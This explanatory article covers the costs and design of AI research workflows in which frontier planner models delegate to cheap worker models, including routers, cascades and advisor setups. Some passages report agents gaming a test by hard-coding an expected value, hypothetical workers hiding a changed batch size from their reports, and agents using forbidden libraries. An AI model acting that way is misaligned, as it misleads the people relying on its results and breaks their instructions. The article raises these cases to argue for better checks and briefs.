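# Frontier planners and cheap worker models in AI research workflows

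## Planner models, worker models and the work of AI research

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Companies sell access to several such models at very different prices. In late 2026, Anthropic's most capable generally available model cost eighty times as much per unit of text as its cheapest. An AI research project, such as a test of a new way to train a model, can use several models at once. A *frontier model*, one of the most capable and most expensive at the time, plans the work and judges the results. Cheaper models search through code, run experiments and gather the numbers. The model in charge is called the *planner* (some papers use lead, orchestrator or manager), and the models it hands work to are called *workers* or subagents. How much of AI research the workers can do depends a good deal on what one counts, because of how these systems spend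 money.

### The agent loop

On its own, a model only produces text. It becomes an agent when software called a *harness* gives it tools and calls it in a loop. Suppose the job is to find out why a training script crashes. The harness sends the model a description of the job and a list of tools. The model outputs a command, such as one to open the script. The harness runs the command, adds the contents of the file to the text so far, and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs a message that the job is finished.

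The model keeps no memory between calls. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the harness therefore has to send the full *context* every time: the instructions, every earlier command and everything the tools have returned. A file that the agent opens at step 3 goes back to the model at every later step, whether or not it still matters. In the paper's benchmark runs, agents later used only 27% of the text that their tools returned.

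Agents read far more than they write. Providers measure text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median call by a coding agent at the software company JetBrains sends about 400 times as many tokens as it receives. The enterprise case study *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports a higher ratio, with 15.31 billion tokens sent and 20.2 million received. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 500 real software bugs and found that an average bug fix used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code.

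### Tokens and prices

Providers bill different kinds of token at different rates. Output tokens, the ones the model generates, cost the most because the model has to produce them one at a time. New input costs less. Cached input, text that the provider processed in an earlier call and kept, costs much less again, though the provider usually adds a surcharge for storing it. Park and colleagues write the cost of one call as

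`C = p_r R + p_w W + p_u U + p_o O`

where R is the number of tokens read from the cache, W the number written to it, U the new input that the harness leaves uncached, O the output, and each p the price of that kind of token.

The prices below, in US dollars per million tokens, come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*. *Flagship models* lists Terra and Luna only at a half-price rate called Flex, so their prices here are double the listed ones.

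| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (OpenAI) | 1.00 | 0.05 | 5.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
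| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

A hypothetical agent on Claude Fable 5.2 starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions. Each call generates 300 tokens, and each call after the first adds 2,000 tokens of new text to the context. After 40 calls the bill is about $1.73, of which $0.88 is for new text, $0.48 for output and $0.37 for re-reading earlier context. After 160 calls it is about $10.54, including $5.34 for re-reading. The bill is about six times as large for four times as many calls because the amount of re-reading grows roughly with the square of the number of calls.

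Actual costs follow the same pattern. In two collections of agent runs, Park and colleagues found that, with caching on, re-reading accounted for 13% and 30% of the cost in the shortest sessions, and 53% and 73% in the longest.

Counting cached input also narrows the price gap between expensive and cheap models. On Claude Haiku 5.5 the 40-call job would cost about 3.6 cents, assuming Haiku could do it in as many calls. That is 49 times cheaper, rather than the 80 times that the headline prices suggest, because the gap on cached input is only twentyfold. Haiku's prices also rise fivefold for any call with more than 100,000 tokens of context, so it saves the most on short jobs.

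These measurements come almost entirely from software engineering. The mechanism is the same for a research agent, since it follows from how the harness calls the model, but the proportions may well differ. One likely difference is that research agents wait longer between calls. Anthropic keeps cached text for five minutes, or for an hour at a higher price. If an agent waits three hours for a training run, its cache expires and it has to pay to store its whole context again. With 100,000 tokens on Fable 5.2, the input to that call costs $1.00 instead of $0.02.

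### A planner and its workers

If an agent runs only on the frontier model, all of this reading is billed at frontier prices. One way to save money is to choose a single model for each job. A *router* chooses before the work starts, while a *cascade* tries a cheap model first and calls a stronger one if it fails. The planner-worker arrangement instead splits each job between models.

Suppose a researcher adjusts how a training program sets the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step. The rate now rises more slowly at the start and falls more steeply at the end. The researcher asks a planner whether these two changes improve a small language model.

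The planner hasn't read the code, so it gives a worker a *brief*, a set of instructions to find every file that affects the learning rate, say what each one does, and change nothing. The worker opens thirty files, reads 80,000 tokens and returns a *report* of 300 words. Only the report enters the planner's context, which avoids the cost of the planner reading the thirty files and re-reading them at every later step.

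Next the planner chooses experiments to settle the question. It orders tests of the old method, the new method and two *ablations*, which are versions that each leave out one part of the change to show how much that part contributes. Each of the four is to be run three times with different random starting points, so that a lucky result isn't mistaken for an improvement. Four workers each take one version, edit the settings, start the runs, watch the logs, restart any runs that crash and report the final error rates. A fifth worker puts the twelve results in a table. The planner reads the table and finds that the version without the slower start does as well as the full change. It concludes that the steeper drop caused the gain, and then either orders a larger test or writes up the result.

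*Delegent* (2026) describes a working system of this kind, which runs on top of Anthropic's coding harness, Claude Code. The frontier model plans, chooses what to delegate, decides whether to trust the workers' results and writes the final answer. It receives each worker's final report but not the worker's tool outputs. Subtasks from the same turn run in parallel. Developers now market frontier models for this role. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page presents the model as a lead agent that can coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand.

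Splitting the job lowers costs even if every worker runs on the same model as the planner. Park and colleagues simulated this by replaying recorded runs with each independent subtask carrying only its own history. Costs fell by 2% in the shortest runs and by 30% in the longest, solely because the model no longer reprocessed the history of other subtasks. The simulation leaves out the cost of writing briefs and reports.

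The short report is also the weak point. If a worker halves the batch size to stop a crash and doesn't report it, the planner will unknowingly compare runs that are not alike. For this sort of reason, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation includes assigning responsibility, matching tasks to abilities and monitoring the work, as well as dividing up the task. They point out that some results cost less to check than others. A computer can check a formal proof, but for open-ended research, their example at the other extreme, the delegator needs either a worker it can trust or expensive oversight.

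### The stages of an AI research project

The learning-rate project passes through most of the stages of AI research. **Choosing a problem** requires knowing what other people have tried and guessing what would be worth finding out. **Designing experiments** means deciding which versions to compare, at what size and with how many repeats. **Writing code** turns the design into something a computer can run. **Running and debugging** covers launching the jobs, watching them and fixing what breaks. **Interpreting results** means deciding what can be concluded from them, including whether an impressive result is only due to a bug. **Writing up** is the last stage, but the order is loose in practice, and a strange result sends people back to the design or the code.

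Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, based on David Owen's 2024 interviews, divides the work slightly differently, into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analyzing results, communication and studying other work. When Owen asked about automation, all the participants focused on software engineering tasks.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the US government's database of occupations, gives a much finer list of more than sixty tasks in six categories. It rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it from end to end with little or no human involvement), though it describes the ratings as quite subjective. Epoch AI tried to split any task whose two halves could plausibly be automated at very different times, and a similar rule would be useful for delegation. "Running experiments" includes both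 restarting a crashed job and noticing that a run is going suspiciously well, and a model that can do the first may be hopeless at the second.

Software benchmarks cover only the middle of this sequence. Bai and colleagues sorted one coding model's steps into phases. About 30% of the steps went to exploring the code, 34% to fixing the bug and 17% to testing the fix, with the rest going to setup and closing checks. But the model started with a bug that somebody had already described, and the benchmark's own tests determined whether the fix worked, so the model hardly had to choose a problem or decide what an ambiguous result meant.

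### Three units for the delegated share

The *delegated share* is the part of a job that the worker models do, and one can measure it in at least three units. The share of tokens is the workers' tokens divided by all the tokens in the project. The share of dollars is the workers' portion of the bill for model calls. The share of labor is the estimated hours a skilled person would need for the workers' parts of the project, divided by the estimated hours for the whole project.

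With invented numbers, the learning-rate project might look like this:

| Unit | Planner | Workers | Delegated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 million | 90 million | 90% |
| Dollars | 7 | 3 | 30% |
| Labor | 8 hours | 12 hours | 60% |

The workers use most of the tokens because they open the files and read the logs, but they account for a small part of the bill because the planner's tokens cost, on average, 21 times as much. A person would need twelve hours to do the workers' share: two to find the right code, eight to run and repair the experiments, and two to tabulate the results. The planner's share, which is design, interpretation and writing, would take a person eight hours.

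The labor figure is the most interesting of the three and the easiest to change by choosing which work to count. In this example, the researcher had already picked the question. If ten hours of reading and thinking to arrive at it were included, the workers' share of the labor would drop from 60% to 40%, even though they did the same work. The dollar figure leaves out the chips that the training runs occupy, which cost the same whichever model starts the runs.

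Shares of tokens, spending and labor differ in practice as well. Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, describes a personal setup with three tiers of model, in which the cheapest tier uses most of the tokens but the other two account for most of the spending. Tokens are also a poor guide to labor, so workers that used 90% of the tokens haven't necessarily done 90% of the work. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' estimates of how long each bug would take a professional to fix, and found a rank correlation of only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. About 7% of the bugs rated under fifteen minutes used more tokens than the average bug rated over an hour. At JetBrains, Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 engineers for five weeks and found that engineers made only about 10% more commits (saved changes to the code) in weeks when they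 used twice as many tokens. Commits are a crude measure of work and the engineers chose how much to use the agents, so that last figure is weak evidence on its own.

The share of the work that cheap models can do determines how much research a budget can buy. Fortune (2026), citing a company blog post, reported that by mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 a day in computing to run AI agents, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The invented project costs $10 in model calls with cheap workers. It would cost about $70 if the frontier model did everything and used as many tokens, so $600 pays for sixty such projects or for eight. If cheap models can do most of the work, the same money therefore buys several times as much research labor, although more labor need not mean proportionally more results. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group, wrote in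 July that agents outperform people at low budgets and underperform them at high ones. If cheap models can't do most of the work, research is limited by the frontier model's price and by how much of it a provider will let a customer use. The software experiments in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) suggest that some of this limit remains even when cheap models do most of the work, since the planner set the ceiling on what a team could achieve and the workers affected how cheaply the team got near it.

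## Choosing one model per job: routers and cascades

Routers and cascades are simpler than a planner with workers because they only choose which model does the job and don't divide it up. The basic methods date from 2023 and 2024, when a typical job was a single question that a model could answer in one call, and they still work well for such questions. They are harder to apply to an agent that makes dozens or hundreds of calls, and much of the recent work on routing tries to adapt them to agents.

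### Routers

Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, built a router to choose between GPT-4 and the much cheaper Mixtral-8x7B. For each question q, the router estimates the probability that the strong model's answer would beat the weak model's, and compares it with a threshold α:

`use the strong model if P(strong wins | q) ≥ α, otherwise use the weak one`

A higher α sends more questions to the cheap model, so the operator can set it to fit a budget.

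The estimate comes from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Ong and colleagues started with 80,000 of these votes, but the average pair of models accounted for fewer than 0.1% of them. So they sorted the models into ten tiers by rank, and counted any vote between a model in the top two tiers and one in the third as a comparison between a strong model and a weak one. They also bought about 120,000 extra comparisons, judged by GPT-4, for around $700. The router trains on the questions and the winners, but not the answers, and so learns which kinds of question the stronger models tend to answer better.

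In one test, the router had to send about 37% of the questions to GPT-4 to close half the quality gap between the two models, compared with 50% if questions were picked at random. The router's predictions are therefore informative but far from perfect, and much of the saving comes from having a cheap model that is often good enough. On some benchmarks, the routers cut costs by more than half with little loss of quality.

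A router can also fail because of its training data. *Breaking the Tie* (2026) traces a failure called routing collapse to labels based on whether a model succeeds on a single question. It proposes grouping similar questions and training the router on how each model does across the group.

### Cascades

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested a cascade on financial headlines, where the task was to say what a headline implied about the price of gold. GPT-J, a small, cheap model, answered first. A separate scoring model, trained on examples of right and wrong answers, then used the headline and the answer to produce a score between 0 and 1. If the score was above 0.96, the cascade accepted the answer. Otherwise it sent the headline to a second model, J1-Large, and accepted that answer if it scored above 0.37. GPT-4 answered the rest.

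The cascade cost 80% less than using GPT-4 for everything, and its accuracy was 1.5% higher. Accuracy could improve because the models made different mistakes. On about 6% of the headlines, a cheap model was right where GPT-4 was wrong. Chen and colleagues reported savings of up to 98%. But their tasks were all short and had known answers, and they had thousands of labeled examples for training the scorer and setting the thresholds.

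*AutoMix* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for a trained scorer by having the cheap model check its own answers. The model answers a question about a passage. The software then asks it several times whether the answer agrees with the passage, and uses the share of favorable verdicts as a measure of confidence. In one example, the model answers that a Chinese emperor drank tea in 1990, and the check catches the error because the passage gives a date of about 2737 BC. Because the verdicts are noisy, another component learns from as few as 50 examples how far to trust them. It can also learn to leave a question with the cheap model when a larger model would probably get it wrong too, which avoids paying for the larger model. *AutoMix* cut costs by more than half for comparable performance.

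Routing and cascading turn out to be versions of the same calculation. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, score each model i on a question x as

`τ_i(x) = q_i(x) − λ c_i(x)`

where q is the estimated quality of the answer, c the estimated cost, and λ a number that sets how much quality is worth a given amount of money. A router picks the model with the highest score once. Their combined method, cascade routing, picks a model, looks at its answer, updates the estimates and picks again, with the freedom to skip models or to stop. It improved on other methods by up to 8% on RouterBench, a benchmark for routers, and by 14% on SWE-Bench, a set of software bugs.

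They also found that, contrary to a common belief, a cascade can be worthwhile without models of very different sizes. It does need a good estimate of whether an answer is right, which is fairly easy to get for a question about a passage but often not for an experiment.

### What a cascade costs

Let F be the cost of having the frontier model do a job, c the cost of a cheap attempt, v the cost of checking it, and p the share of cheap attempts that pass the check. The cascade pays for the cheap attempt and the check every time. It pays for the frontier model only when the check fails, so

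`expected cost = c + v + (1 − p) F`

Suppose a cheap attempt costs 10% as much as a frontier attempt, the check costs 5%, and 60% of cheap attempts pass. The expected cost is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.55 of the frontier price. The cascade saves money whenever pF is greater than c + v, so in this example it breaks even when 15% of cheap attempts pass. At late-2026 prices, the cheap attempt may cost far less than 10%. If Claude Haiku 5.5 could do the 40-call job described earlier, it would cost about 2% of what it would cost with Claude Fable 5.2, and the check may well cost more than the attempt.

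The formula has a serious gap because it ignores wrong answers that pass the check. A check that accepted everything would make p equal to 1 and lower the cost to 0.15, however many answers were wrong. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend dividing the total cost, including human review and rework, by the number of results that pass the quality check. This is better than counting cheap calls, but it still counts every accepted result as a good one.

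Take 100 jobs with the same prices. The cheap model gets 55 right and 45 wrong. The check passes 52 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones, which gives the same 60% acceptance rate and the same bill. If e is the share of all jobs in which a wrong answer gets through, and D is the damage that one such answer does, the full cost is

`expected cost = c + v + (1 − p) F + e D`

With e at 8%, the saving of 0.45 disappears once a wrong answer costs more than about 5.6 frontier attempts. (Strictly, e should include only mistakes that the frontier model would have avoided.) One wrong label among ten thousand does almost no damage, but a wrong ablation result can lead a team to spend a week of compute on the wrong version of a method, which would cost far more than six frontier attempts.

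### Why long research jobs fit badly

In the learning-rate project, a router would have to choose a model after reading only a request to find out whether two changes improve a small language model. The request doesn't show whether the training code is clean or messy, or whether the results will be ambiguous. *EdgeWise* (2026) notes that, in routing generally, the question alone may not reflect how difficult the work turns out to be, and that existing methods may not scale to long coding and deep-research tasks.

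The model the router picks has to do the entire job. A cheap model might be good at finding files and restarting crashed runs, but it would also have to design the experiments and interpret them. Longer jobs also leave more room for mistakes. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake 54% of the time, and 100 steps only 5% of the time. These figures are too pessimistic because real agents can notice and repair some of their errors, but small models still rarely finish long coding tasks alone. According to *MTRouter* (2026), a frontier model is wasted on most of the turns, but a cheap one may fail disastrously at the few that matter.

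A cascade at least evaluates the finished work before accepting it, but the cheap model's confidence is a poor basis for that decision. Aggarwal and colleagues could check each answer against a passage that contained the facts, but still acknowledge earlier findings that self-checks are noisy and not very effective for reasoning. Mane built a coding task in which the honest outcome was a failing test. In 10 of 13 configurations, all using models from one family, the agent made the test pass by hard-coding the expected value. The trial was small and informal, but a cascade that relied on that test would have accepted all ten results. Research often lacks even such a test, because nobody knows beforehand what the error rate of an ablation should be.

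Failed attempts also use up experiments. Suppose each attempt at a job needs training runs that cost E, and the frontier model has to repeat them if the cheap model's attempt fails. The cascade then costs c + v + E + (1 − p)(F + E), against F + E for the frontier model alone. Keeping the cheap attempt at 0.10, the check at 0.05 and the acceptance rate at 60% gives:

| Cost of experiments per attempt | Cascade | Frontier model alone | Acceptance rate needed to break even |
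|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 15% |
| Same as the frontier model's calls | 1.95 | 2.00 | 57.5% |
| Nine times the frontier model's calls | 13.15 | 10.00 | 91.5% |

When the experiments cost nine times as much as the model, the cascade is almost a third more expensive than using the frontier model from the start. The frontier model could save money by reusing some of the runs from the failed attempt, but something would first have to establish which runs are sound. A failed attempt also delays the research, regardless of expense. If the cheap model spends three days on training runs without success, the frontier model starts three days late.

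There is some evidence from shorter jobs with several steps. *AgentRouter* (2026) reports a test on 2,400 jobs of 4 to 12 steps each. Applying the RouteLLM method at each step cost 31% less than using the strongest model throughout, and completed 94% as many jobs. A FrugalGPT cascade cost 44% less and completed 97% as many. These results are good, but the strongest model in the test was GPT-4o, which is now very old, and even 12 steps is short for a research project.

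### Changing models during a job

An obvious fix is to let the harness change models partway through. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, found ten that use more than one model, mostly to save money on mechanical steps. SWE-agent and AutoCodeRover restart the task with a different model configuration after a failed attempt. This is close to an ordinary cascade, and it throws away the failed attempt.

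*TACIT-Switch* (2026) instead lets the strong model continue from the point the cheap one has reached, and treats the timing of the switch as the main problem. If the switch comes too early, the strong model does work the cheap one could have done, and if it comes too late, the job may be beyond repair. The right moment is hard to identify from past runs. When both models succeed at a job, the records don't show when a rescue would have been needed, and when both fail, they don't show that switching would have helped.

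It is also hard to tell which steps matter. A careless choice of baseline at step 5 may do no visible harm until someone interprets the results at step 80, so *Agentic Routing* (2026) chooses a model at each step but evaluates those choices by the outcome of the whole task. *MTRouter* learns from recorded runs to estimate how a job will end, given the job's history and the model that takes the next turn. It succeeded with fewer model switches than Router-R1, an earlier method, partly because it did not react to every temporary error.

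Switching models less often also saves money, because a new model has nothing in its cache. After 40 calls, the agent in the earlier example has 88,000 tokens of context, and handing it over to Fable 5.2 would cost about $0.88 before Fable generated any output. One way to avoid most of this cost is to assign models while planning, so that each part of the job starts fresh on a suitable model. This largely merges the router with the planner. *Planner-as-Router* (2026) cut costs by 44% this way compared with using a frontier model for everything, but lost 2.9 points of accuracy.

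### A cheap model with a frontier advisor

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) presents an inversion of the planner-worker pattern, in which the cheap model runs the agent loop from start to finish and calls a stronger model when it reaches a decision it can't reasonably settle. The stronger model sends back a plan, a correction or a signal to stop.

The cheap model consults the advisor through a tool call. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation, the cheap model decides only when to call and can't phrase a question. The provider's server sends the advisor the whole transcript, including the instructions and all tool results, and the cheap model receives the advice as text and continues. An advisor could therefore see the halved batch size that a worker might leave out of its report to a planner, but it has no tools, so it can't open a file that the cheap model never read.

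Anthropic tested this arrangement in April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the advisor. On 300 software problems in nine programming languages, adding the advisor to Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the score by 2.7 percentage points and cut the cost per task by 11.9%. But Sonnet used extended reasoning only when it ran alone, and it had a specially written prompt when it ran with the advisor, so some of the saving may not be due to the advisor. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, the advisor raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 19.7% to 41.2%. That was still 29% below Sonnet's score on its own, but it cost 85% less.

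Results for newer models are similar. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports company figures for Claude Sonnet 5 advised by Claude Fable 5 on SWE-bench Pro, another set of coding tasks. The pair reached about 92% of the score of Fable alone at 63% of the cost, and Sonnet consulted Fable roughly once per task.

Anthropic attributes the low cost of using an advisor to its short output, typically 400 to 700 tokens of text, but the advisor also has to read the transcript, which is why even a single consultation can limit the saving to 37%. Suppose Haiku 5.5 does the 40-call job for 3.6 cents, and Fable 5.2 advises it after the fifth call and again at the end. The transcript is 18,000 tokens long at the first consultation and 88,000 at the second. Caching for the advisor is off by default, so Fable reads both at full price. If it generates 1,600 tokens each time, including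 its reasoning, the first consultation costs $0.21 and the second $0.77, about 21 times as much as all of Haiku's work. The whole job costs about $1.01, compared with $1.73 for Fable working alone. Turning caching on wouldn't help here, since Anthropic puts its break-even at about three consultations per conversation.

So it matters a great deal when the cheap model consults the advisor. Anthropic recommends an early call, after the model has read a few files but before it has settled on an approach, and another on difficult tasks once test results are in. Cheap models don't reliably do this. Reminding Haiku 4.5 to consult the advisor if it hadn't done so in its first turn raised pass rates by about 7 points. But on workloads where the first consultation normally came at the seventh turn or later, the same reminder coincided with a drop of 3 to 4 points, presumably because the advisor had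 too little information that early. A stricter prompt that made Haiku consult the advisor before changing anything raised scores by about 7.5 points on coding but lowered them by about 4 on web browsing.

None of these tests involved running machine-learning experiments, though the documentation lists multistep research pipelines among the suitable uses. Debugging a training run looks like a good fit because it has long routine stretches and an occasional hard decision. Designing the experiments looks like a worse fit. Anthropic advises against this arrangement when every turn needs the stronger model's full ability, and a cheap model that doesn't recognize a confounded comparison is unlikely to consult the stronger model about it.

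### Research jobs that still suit routing

Some AI research tasks are much like processing the headlines in the FrugalGPT experiment. Examples include labeling a dataset, sorting thousands of failures by type, and grading a new model's benchmark answers. Each item is short and independent, a model can handle it in one call, and a failed attempt wastes a fraction of a cent.

Suppose a team has 50,000 answers to grade, with 1,000 tokens of input and 50 of output for each. Fable 5.2 would cost $500, and Haiku 5.5 would cost $6.25. If Haiku graded everything and Fable regraded the 10% with the lowest confidence, the total would be about $56. The team could first have both models grade 500 answers, for around $5, and see where they disagree. A team building a cascade for long research projects usually lacks such a sample, because it would have to run hundreds of projects twice to get one.

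Comparing models is worthwhile even for work that looks simple. Fronset's *When to Escalate From the Small Model* (2026), a commercial benchmark, found that Haiku 5.5 did as well as Claude Opus 5.5 at matching items to categories, and made Haiku the default for that job. For selecting authoritative sources, the larger of two GLM models scored 8.65 out of 10 and the smaller 8.11, so the larger one goes first. The models also failed in different ways. In one classification task, Qwen 3.7 Plus mostly failed by giving answers that were too terse, which software can detect and escalate. Muse Spark 1.3 mostly assigned the wrong class, an error that can't be detected from the form of the answer.

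Random grading errors do little harm because they affect both sides of a comparison about equally, but errors that favor one side can produce a false result. Suppose a cheap grader scores long answers too highly and the new training method happens to produce longer ones. The method will appear to work, and grading another 50,000 answers will only make the false result look more certain. The team can catch this by having the frontier model regrade a random sample from each side, including answers the cheap grader scored with high confidence.

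## Splitting a job and handing the parts to workers

When a planner divides a job, no single model has to be good at all of it. But the planner has to choose the parts, explain each one to a worker model that has no information about the rest, and combine the results. Companies have mostly learned to do this by trial and error, so much of the evidence comes from engineering reports rather than controlled comparisons.

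### Anthropic's Research system

*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaGPT, a 2023 system that gave models fixed roles in a software team, such as product manager and architect. Letting a lead model decide what to delegate became much better known in June 2025 through Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an account of the company's Research feature. Willison (2025), a programmer who had been skeptical of using several agents at once, wrote that the article had changed his mind.

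Anthropic's Research feature answers questions by searching the web and the user's own documents. The planner, Claude Opus 4, works out a plan and saves it outside its context, because the harness cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then gives different aspects of the question to workers running Claude Sonnet 4, and orders more searches if their findings aren't enough.

On an internal test, this arrangement outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The planner split the search among workers and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

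That comparison changes the number of tokens as well as the structure. Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so the multi-agent system probably used nearly four times as many as the single agent. On BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. A fairer test would give a single Opus 4 agent as many tokens as the multi-agent system, but Anthropic's account doesn't include such a test.

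Still, it isn't obvious how one agent with a 200,000-token context could use that many tokens well, and Anthropic's own explanation is that separate contexts add room for parallel reasoning. The 90.2% figure is therefore decent evidence that workers are a good way to spend more on a broad search, but not that a team beats a single agent at the same cost. The feature's name can also mislead, since finding board members is much closer to a literature search than to running experiments.

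### Deciding where to split

Early versions of Anthropic's system sometimes started 50 workers for a simple question. Anthropic dealt with this by writing rules of thumb into the planner's instructions: one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four workers making 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and perhaps more than ten workers for complex research.

How well a job splits depends mostly on how much the parts need each other's results. The training runs in the learning-rate project don't, so separate workers can handle them. Tracking down a bug is different, because each test depends on the result of the last. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives the cost of dividing k strictly ordered steps among several agents as

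`C = k c_step + Σ (c_comm + c_recon)`

where the sum runs over the handoffs, c_comm is the cost of passing on a result, and c_recon is the cost of rebuilding what the previous agent knew. A single agent pays only the first term. If every agent runs on the same model and the handoffs bring no new information or abilities, they are a pure loss. On PlanCraft, a strictly sequential task, every multi-agent design did worse than a single agent, by between 39.1% and 70.1%.

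Cheaper workers make delegation more worthwhile, but not by enough to justify splitting a job into many small parts. Suppose a debugging job takes twenty steps, each costing 10 cents on the frontier model and 1 cent on a worker, and each brief or report costs 15 cents to write and read. Giving the whole job to one worker saves $1.80 on the steps and costs 30 cents for the brief and report. Giving it to ten workers in turn, two steps each, saves the same $1.80 but costs $3.00 for the ten briefs and ten reports.

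Parallel work can also be split too finely. Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, describes a session in which two of four workers had different tasks in the same part of a program, so both had to learn the same architecture and testing conventions before starting. Garg advises giving tasks that require the same knowledge to the same worker. This is one engineer's account of one session, but the same duplication would occur if four workers each had to learn how the training code sets the learning rate. Sending a fifth worker to find out first, then giving its notes to the other four, avoids most of this duplication.

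Some decisions should stay with the planner. In the learning-rate project, these include how long to train, which data to test on and what counts as the old method. If each worker settled them separately, the four results wouldn't be comparable. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, ran into this problem with its own agents. *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, a July 2026 report by Lin, says that Cursor's planners now make the design decisions and have to ensure that no two branches of the work decide the same question. If a branch is too large for one planner, a *subplanner* takes it over and divides it further.

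A reasonable rule for research is that the planner decides anything that affects more than one subtask. But a planner that hasn't read the code may miss some of these decisions. For example, the training script might use a smaller test set for short runs. So exploration has to come before the final split, and the explorer's report should list the choices it found as well as the files.

### Writing the brief

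Ruan and colleagues describe any worker by four things:

`worker = (instruction, context, tools, model)`

The instruction gives the objective and the criteria for success. The context is the background the planner selects for the subtask. The tools determine what the worker can do, and the model determines how well and at what price it does it. In their system, the planner can only create workers, by filling in these four fields, or finish with an answer. It can't open a file or run a command itself, so it can't make up for a bad brief by doing the work.

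Of the four, context is the easiest to get wrong. Ruan and colleagues tested it on 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and other tools, while keeping the worker's model, tools and standing instructions the same. Workers scored 86% with only an instruction, 84% with the planner's entire context, and 96% with selected background. However, the paper's scores by difficulty level work out to 84%, 84% and 92%, which would make the gap only four questions. The result is plausible, since a worker can miss earlier findings if it gets too little background or has to pick them out of too much, but it's weak evidence for the size of the effect.

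Instructions can fail because they are too short. Anthropic at first let its planner write briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker looked into the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others investigated the same 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that a worker needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, a set of lecture slides, adds a budget and a rule for when to stop.

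Suppose the planner wants to test the learning-rate change without the slower start. A bad brief would be:

> Run the ablation without the slower start and tell me whether it still works. Be thorough.

A good one would be:

> Objective: Measure the validation loss of a schedule that combines the old start with the new, steeper drop.
>
> Context: We are comparing four learning-rate schedules, and other workers are testing the other three. The results are comparable only if nothing but the schedule differs. An earlier worker found that `schedule.py` sets the rate and `small.yaml` overrides it. Read `notes/schedule.md` first.
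>
> Task: Copy `small.yaml` into your own folder, set the warm-up to 500 steps and the decay to "steep", and train for 20,000 steps with random seeds 1, 2 and 3.
>
> Limits: Do not change the batch size, data, model or evaluation code, and do not edit shared files. If a run crashes, restart it once with the same settings. If it crashes again, stop and report the error. Use at most 40 GPU-hours.
>
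> Tools: You may read the repository, write to `runs/old_start/`, and start or stop your own jobs.
>
> Report: Give the validation loss at step 20,000 for each seed, the path to each log, and every setting that differs from `small.yaml`. List all restarts, warnings and departures from this brief. Do not judge whether the new schedule is better.

With the bad brief, a worker could remove the gradual start altogether instead of restoring the old one. It could run a single seed, or halve the batch size after a crash without mentioning it. The worker also can't judge "whether it still works", because that depends on three experiments it can't see. The longer brief is roughly 300 tokens and costs about a cent to generate on Claude Fable 5.2, which is very little compared with the cost of 40 hours on a graphics processor.

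Cursor's experience building a web browser with agents suggests how to word the limits. In *Towards self-driving codebases* (February 2026), Lin reports that prohibitions such as "no partial implementations" worked better than reminders to finish. The agents were told to build the browser from scratch, but they used outside libraries until a later brief listed which ones were off limits. Giving numbers also helped. The instruction to "generate many tasks" produced few, while asking for 20 to 100 produced much more ambitious plans.

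But Lin also warns that a model given a list tends to concentrate on the list and neglect everything else. That narrow focus suits an ablation, where the planner has already made the interesting decisions. It suits an investigation of a sudden jump in the training loss poorly, because a planner that could list the right checks would almost know the cause. A brief for that job should give the aim, the evidence so far and the limits, and let the worker choose the method. The worker then probably needs to be a better model.

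### Choosing tools and models, and running workers together

Restricting a worker's tools protects the other workers. In Garg's session, one agent ran `git stash`, a command that sets aside uncommitted changes across a whole project, while others were editing files in the same project. Nothing broke, but it easily could have. In the learning-rate project, a worker that edited the shared `schedule.py` could alter three other experiments without touching their settings. Cursor gives each worker its own copy of the code, which is a good default for experiments too.

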